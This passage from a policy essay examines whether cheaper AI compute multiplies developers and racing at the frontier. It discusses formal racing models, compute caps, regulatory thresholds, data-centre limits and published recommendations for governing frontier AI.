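The argument that cheaper compute leads to more racing uses "actors" in two senses. Cheaper training increases the number of developers above a fixed level of capability. But racing mostly concerns developers at the relative frontier, and cheaper compute does little to change their number. Evidence that more organisations can build a dangerous model therefore does not show that more of them are racing.

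### From more chips to more capable actors

More supply probably makes training cheaper than it would otherwise be. Chip rents rose in 2026 even though supply grew, but they would presumably have risen further with fewer chips.

It is unclear how much of the fall in cost a government could prevent. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, better algorithms would still cut the cost of reaching a given performance by almost two-thirds a year, at the 2.8-fold rate used earlier. A developer with a tenth of the money it needs would wait 2.2 years instead of 1.7, and one with a hundredth would wait about 4.5 years instead of 3.3. The delay could be longer if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms or to get the full benefit from them.

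The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came to a similar view in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). The report projects that the cost of training a model to any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. It estimates that if export controls were fully effective, an actor limited to older chips could pay about ten times as much for a training run by 2027. Such an actor would still reach frontier capabilities only two to three years after they were first achieved, provided new algorithms remained widely available.

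Many dangerous capabilities also have a fixed level at which most of the harm becomes possible, so developers on constant budgets would eventually reach it. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include helping to make a pathogen, reproducing a software vulnerability, and automating a phishing campaign.

But most people who obtain such a capability will not have trained the model themselves. Open-weight models can match the best closed ones within months, while a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget must wait much longer for costs to fall enough to train an equivalent model. One developer that releases its model's weights can therefore spread a capability further than fifty that keep theirs private. A limit on compute helps limit this spread only if it stops that one developer from training the model.

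Some dangerous models may need little compute. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) mentions specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host. Training one would not require a large data centre.

### More teams and more danger

More developers could cause more accidents. If each developer with a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent, ten developers have a 9.6 per cent chance of causing at least one, and fifty have a 39 per cent chance. Real risks vary between developers, and they aren't independent because developers copy each other's methods, including the unsafe ones. Still, the total risk should rise with the number of developers unless newcomers are extremely careful or somebody builds good defences first.

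The effect on racing is less obvious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

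The paper models the race with two numbers, μ and e. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If e, which the paper calls enmity, is 0, a team doesn't mind another team winning, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

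s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
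|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are two exceptions. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and skill matters enough, every team chooses complete safety, and a few more teams make no difference. (The paper says that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but its formula allows for the exception.) When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

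AI developers publish test scores and appear on public leaderboards, so the bottom row of the table is probably the closest to their situation. In that row, the danger depends on the gap between the best team and the second best, because the leader can take precautions if nobody is close behind. A new developer that almost matches the leader makes the race more dangerous, while one that has just trained its first model with 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4, hardly affects it. The table shows a rise in risk because it treats extra teams as being as likely as any other to be near the top, which isn't true of most companies that enter because compute got cheaper.

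A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models speed instead of precautions. It covers a period when AI systems speed up AI research, and each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

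| Competing laboratories | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75 per cent for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it. The probabilities are therefore not forecasts, and only their direction matters here. When a laboratory is added, each one has another rival to win the prize from and takes account of a smaller part of the danger that its own speed creates.

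That result assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race is greatest with three laboratories and weakens as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five laboratories. The model also assumes that every additional laboratory has as much compute as the others, so it applies to new members of the relative frontier, not to small followers.

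In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to take more risks. We can't infer from a two-player experiment what a third player would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over time.

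I therefore expect cheaper compute to raise the risk of accidents and misuse by increasing the number of followers, and to have a much smaller effect on racing.

### Whether slower growth makes AI safer

Suppose the number of developers stays the same and compute gets more expensive for all of them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether they become safer. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety, and safety is harder to achieve in a more capable system. If a developer uses c times as much compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

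c^(α − θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the compute spent on each, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5, more compute lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster when θ is above 1 and raises them when θ is below 1. Quadrupling compute halves those odds if θ is 2 and improves them by 41 per cent if θ is 0.5.

Making compute more expensive is good for safety in the first case but harmful in the second, because developers cut back on safety work too. Jensen and colleagues find the same division between cases when two identical developers compete. They also point out that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody knows which case applies. Their model doesn't allow firms to enter or leave, so it tests the effect of price separately from the effect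 of the number of developers.

A government that slowed construction without supporting safety research might gain very little. In Gan's model, a year of safety research with 5 per cent of a laboratory's compute reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Without such research, a slower pace makes things worse, because people live with dangerous systems for longer without learning more about them.

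Gan's model gives a reason to limit capacity instead of relying on laboratories' promises of restraint. In the model, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it decides to do, so one that halves the share it uses for capability research takes 22 months instead of 18, a delay of only four months. If compute grew more slowly, the same cut would cause a longer delay.

### The case for letting capacity grow

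People who oppose limits on capacity argue that more capacity brings more competition and outside scrutiny, and that limits protect the companies that already have chips. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that regulators who try to preserve bottlenecks could make the industry unnecessarily concentrated and give companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour.

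During the shortage of early 2026, the leading laboratories bought up capacity that smaller companies would normally have rented. A government limit on capacity would probably have similar effects unless the government also decided who got the chips.

Cheaper compute mostly adds followers, though, which weakens the claim about competition. Competition from followers helps, since many customers only need a model that is good enough, but it does little to reduce the power of whoever has the best one. Fogelson and colleagues expect that power to last wherever better performance remains valuable without limit. The owners of the most compute could then set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

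The need for outside scrutiny is a better argument for expanding compute capacity. Outside researchers need models they can inspect in detail, such as the fully open Apertus, and these need not be the largest. Limits on capacity that made such projects unaffordable would deprive researchers of models that the leading companies are unlikely to provide.

Opponents of limits could use another of Gan's results. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. In the model, they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it doesn't account for people who would use the published findings to do harm.

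Part of the disagreement is about whether a single misaligned or misused model is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, the least careful developer determines the risk, and every additional developer is a concern. If many well-behaved systems can contain a bad one, developers' average level of care matters more, and having more developers may even reduce the risk. Fogelson and colleagues set out both views without choosing between them. Better counts of developers wouldn't settle the question, because it depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

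### How a cap can fill the relative frontier

A cap on the size of training runs could cause the close race that its supporters want to avoid. Caputo describes how such a race might arise without any law. When he wrote, the leading companies were reportedly getting disappointing results from larger initial training runs, perhaps because they were running out of good data. He uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that a developer can achieve by scaling up initial training alone.

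If larger training runs stopped bringing the leading companies progress, they would need fewer of the scarce chips suited to those runs, and chips would become cheaper. Other companies could then catch up, and researchers might leave the leaders to start their own. A giant company will put billions into one laboratory when scaling laws make the returns fairly predictable, but if progress depended on uncertain breakthroughs, investors would have more reason to spread their money over many small laboratories.

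A legal cap would stop the leaders' training runs from growing in much the same way. Suppose governments capped runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and a follower's largest run was a hundredth of that. The follower's budget triples every year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4, so its runs grow 4.2-fold a year. Without the cap, the leader's runs would keep growing fivefold a year.

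| Year | Follower's run, in 10^24 FLOP | Leader's compute advantage with the cap | Leader's compute advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 21 | 24 times | 119 times |
| 2 | 88 | 5.7 times | 142 times |
| 3 | 370 | 1.3 times | 169 times |

With the cap, the follower enters the relative frontier during the second year and has almost caught up by the end of the third. Without it, the follower falls further behind even though its runs are growing very fast. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a small gap between the top two teams makes them drop their precautions. A cap would prevent them from competing through larger runs, but they could still compete by skipping tests or releasing models early.

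Better algorithms create a second problem because they raise the capability of every run below the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a run of a given size can achieve after 2.2 years what would have taken ten times as much compute at the start. To keep a particular capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap tenfold about every two years, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rules.

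Caputo also considers that the leaders might find something else to scale. They could use more compute for each answer, generate training data with existing models or automate their own research. Events so far have fit this possibility better. Chips became scarcer in early 2026 although no known training run had exceeded Grok 4's, so the surplus expected to let newcomers in did not appear, at least until November, when there were uncertain signs of one.

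A limit on total capacity makes all chips scarcer and more expensive, whereas a cap on training runs frees some of the leaders' chips for others. Under a capacity limit, fewer developers would cross a fixed threshold, and the richest could keep their lead at the relative frontier by outbidding everyone else. A government mainly worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities might accept these effects, but one worried about concentrated power should not.

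### What each rule assumes about entry

A *fixed compute threshold* makes sense if danger depends on how capable a model is, regardless of what others have built. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials can't evaluate every model.

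Two US federal measures, the AI Diffusion Rule and a 2023 executive order, used 10^26 FLOP instead, but neither is still in force. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in 2025.

Kumar and Manning expect a fixed threshold to cover many more models every year. EU law would not apply to all of them, since it doesn't cover models that developers offer only outside the EU and may not cover image generators.

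A *threshold tied to the largest run* would keep the number of regulated models much steadier. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator checks the size of the largest model and then, for the next three months, covers every new model at least a tenth of that size. This suits a government that worries mainly about new capabilities and expects society to have adapted to older ones, but it works badly for a capability that stays dangerous.

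A cut-off set relative to the largest training run can release developers from the rules as soon as someone trains a larger model. When Grok-3 raised the cut-off in February 2025, about half of the eleven developers then at the relative frontier could have trained another model of the same size without being covered, although their models had not become any safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Outsiders no longer know this, so the law would have to require developers to disclose it.

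*Revenue tests* spare small companies. Illinois's SB 315, for example, sets its threshold at $500 million. Such a test can miss an AI developer that is able to build a dangerous model but has little revenue. A new laboratory with rich investors could pay about $135 million to rent the compute for a 5 × 10^25 FLOP training run before it had sold anything. However, a revenue test makes compliance costs less likely to keep newcomers out.

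*More staff for regulators* would be useful under almost any forecast, since regulators need to watch five leading developers closely and fifty followers at least a little. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models combined with more capacity to supervise, or a narrower scope. Caputo proposes several ways to do more with limited staff. Officials could examine similar models together, or follow the few methods that drive progress instead of every company that uses them. They could also offer free, largely automated safety tests and give participating developers an accreditation that might attract customers or lower their insurance costs.

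Customer checks by cloud companies depend on developers having to rent many chips from a few suppliers. That is roughly the situation now, as Akimitsu reports that three companies have 63 per cent of the cloud market. But the checks would miss developers that own their chips, and they would have to cover smaller and smaller customers as algorithms improve. The newest American rule on remote access sets its limit at about 760 H100s. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, that many chips would be enough in under two years to match a model that takes 5,200 to train today.

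Caputo would extend such checks to the use of finished models. Cloud companies would report any customer who uses more compute to run a model than was used to train it. He admits that this is more intrusive, because the cloud company has to learn something about what its customers are doing. He also admits that dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of compute.

*Limits on building data centres*, such as the Texas pause of August 2026 and proposed moratoria, can be judged without knowing whether more compute leads to more AI developers if their purpose is to protect the electricity supply, water or neighbours. A local pause is a poor way to limit the number of developers, because companies can build in another state or country and those that already have data centres in the area gain an advantage. Even a worldwide pause would act slowly, because data centres take one to two years to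 build and many are already under construction.

*Reserved public capacity* rests on the belief that capable teams exist and lack only chips. Jensen and colleagues warn that if safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping a weaker developer catch up can make both developers cut corners, and helping the stronger one is often safer. In their model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals. Such a subsidy would be an odd policy for anyone who also cares about competition. For now, the warning hardly applies to public programmes, because the models they have funded are too far behind to put pressure on the leaders.

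*Competition rules on long contracts* could help if contract terms are what keep newcomers out. The deposit on a three-year contract can exceed the rent for the training run, so shorter contracts or smaller deposits would let more developers reach a fixed threshold. The rules would help less at the relative frontier if the market can support only a few leaders. Regulators would have to be careful, because lenders rely on long contracts when they finance new data centres. They would probably need to object to particular terms rather than to concentration, since Akimitsu gives a concentration index of 1,410 for the cloud market, below the American cut-off of 1,800.

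*International caps* depend on a few governments being able to supervise everyone who could approach the limit, which is fairly realistic today. By Akimitsu's count, which uses a broad definition of "frontier", Chinese and American organisations released 147 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, so an agreement between two governments could have covered about 90% of them. A cap would get harder to supervise as followers in other countries caught up.

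Gan's model suggests why such a cap would have to be binding. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and even if all of them moved at the pace that is best for the group, each would gain by speeding up. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model the race continues at the same speed.

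### Three sets of recommendations

Summarising their work with Brown on compute efficiency, Heim and Pilz argue that governments should watch the largest users of compute most closely, because new dangers will usually appear there first. They say these companies should test their models, protect them against theft and report their findings to governments, so that defences can be built before others can reproduce a dangerous capability. If a capability is much easier to use for attack than to defend against, they think governments may need to restrict irresponsible actors' access to compute to allow more time for building defences.

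CNAS has more confidence in compute as a basis for regulation, since it expects training frontier models to keep requiring huge amounts of compute for ten to fifteen years. But it also expects capabilities to spread quickly once someone has developed them. It therefore recommends combining rules on compute with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on certain trained models. The rules on models would address companies obtaining a finished model instead of training their own, which limits on chips can't prevent.

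Fogelson and colleagues want policymakers to decide first which measure of a capability matters, though they don't propose a particular rule. The choice matters because the same restriction can have a lasting effect on one measure and only a temporary effect on another. For example, export controls might keep a rival permanently behind in the length of the tasks its models can complete, but only delay those models' ability to help someone make a pathogen.

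All three accept that restricting compute can give governments time. Heim and Pilz would use it to prepare defences, CNAS would also control the models, and Fogelson and colleagues would first ask whether the delay is temporary. None recommends slowing the growth of the world's total capacity. Their proposals concern who can use large amounts of compute and what those users must do, which a government can regulate while the total keeps growing.
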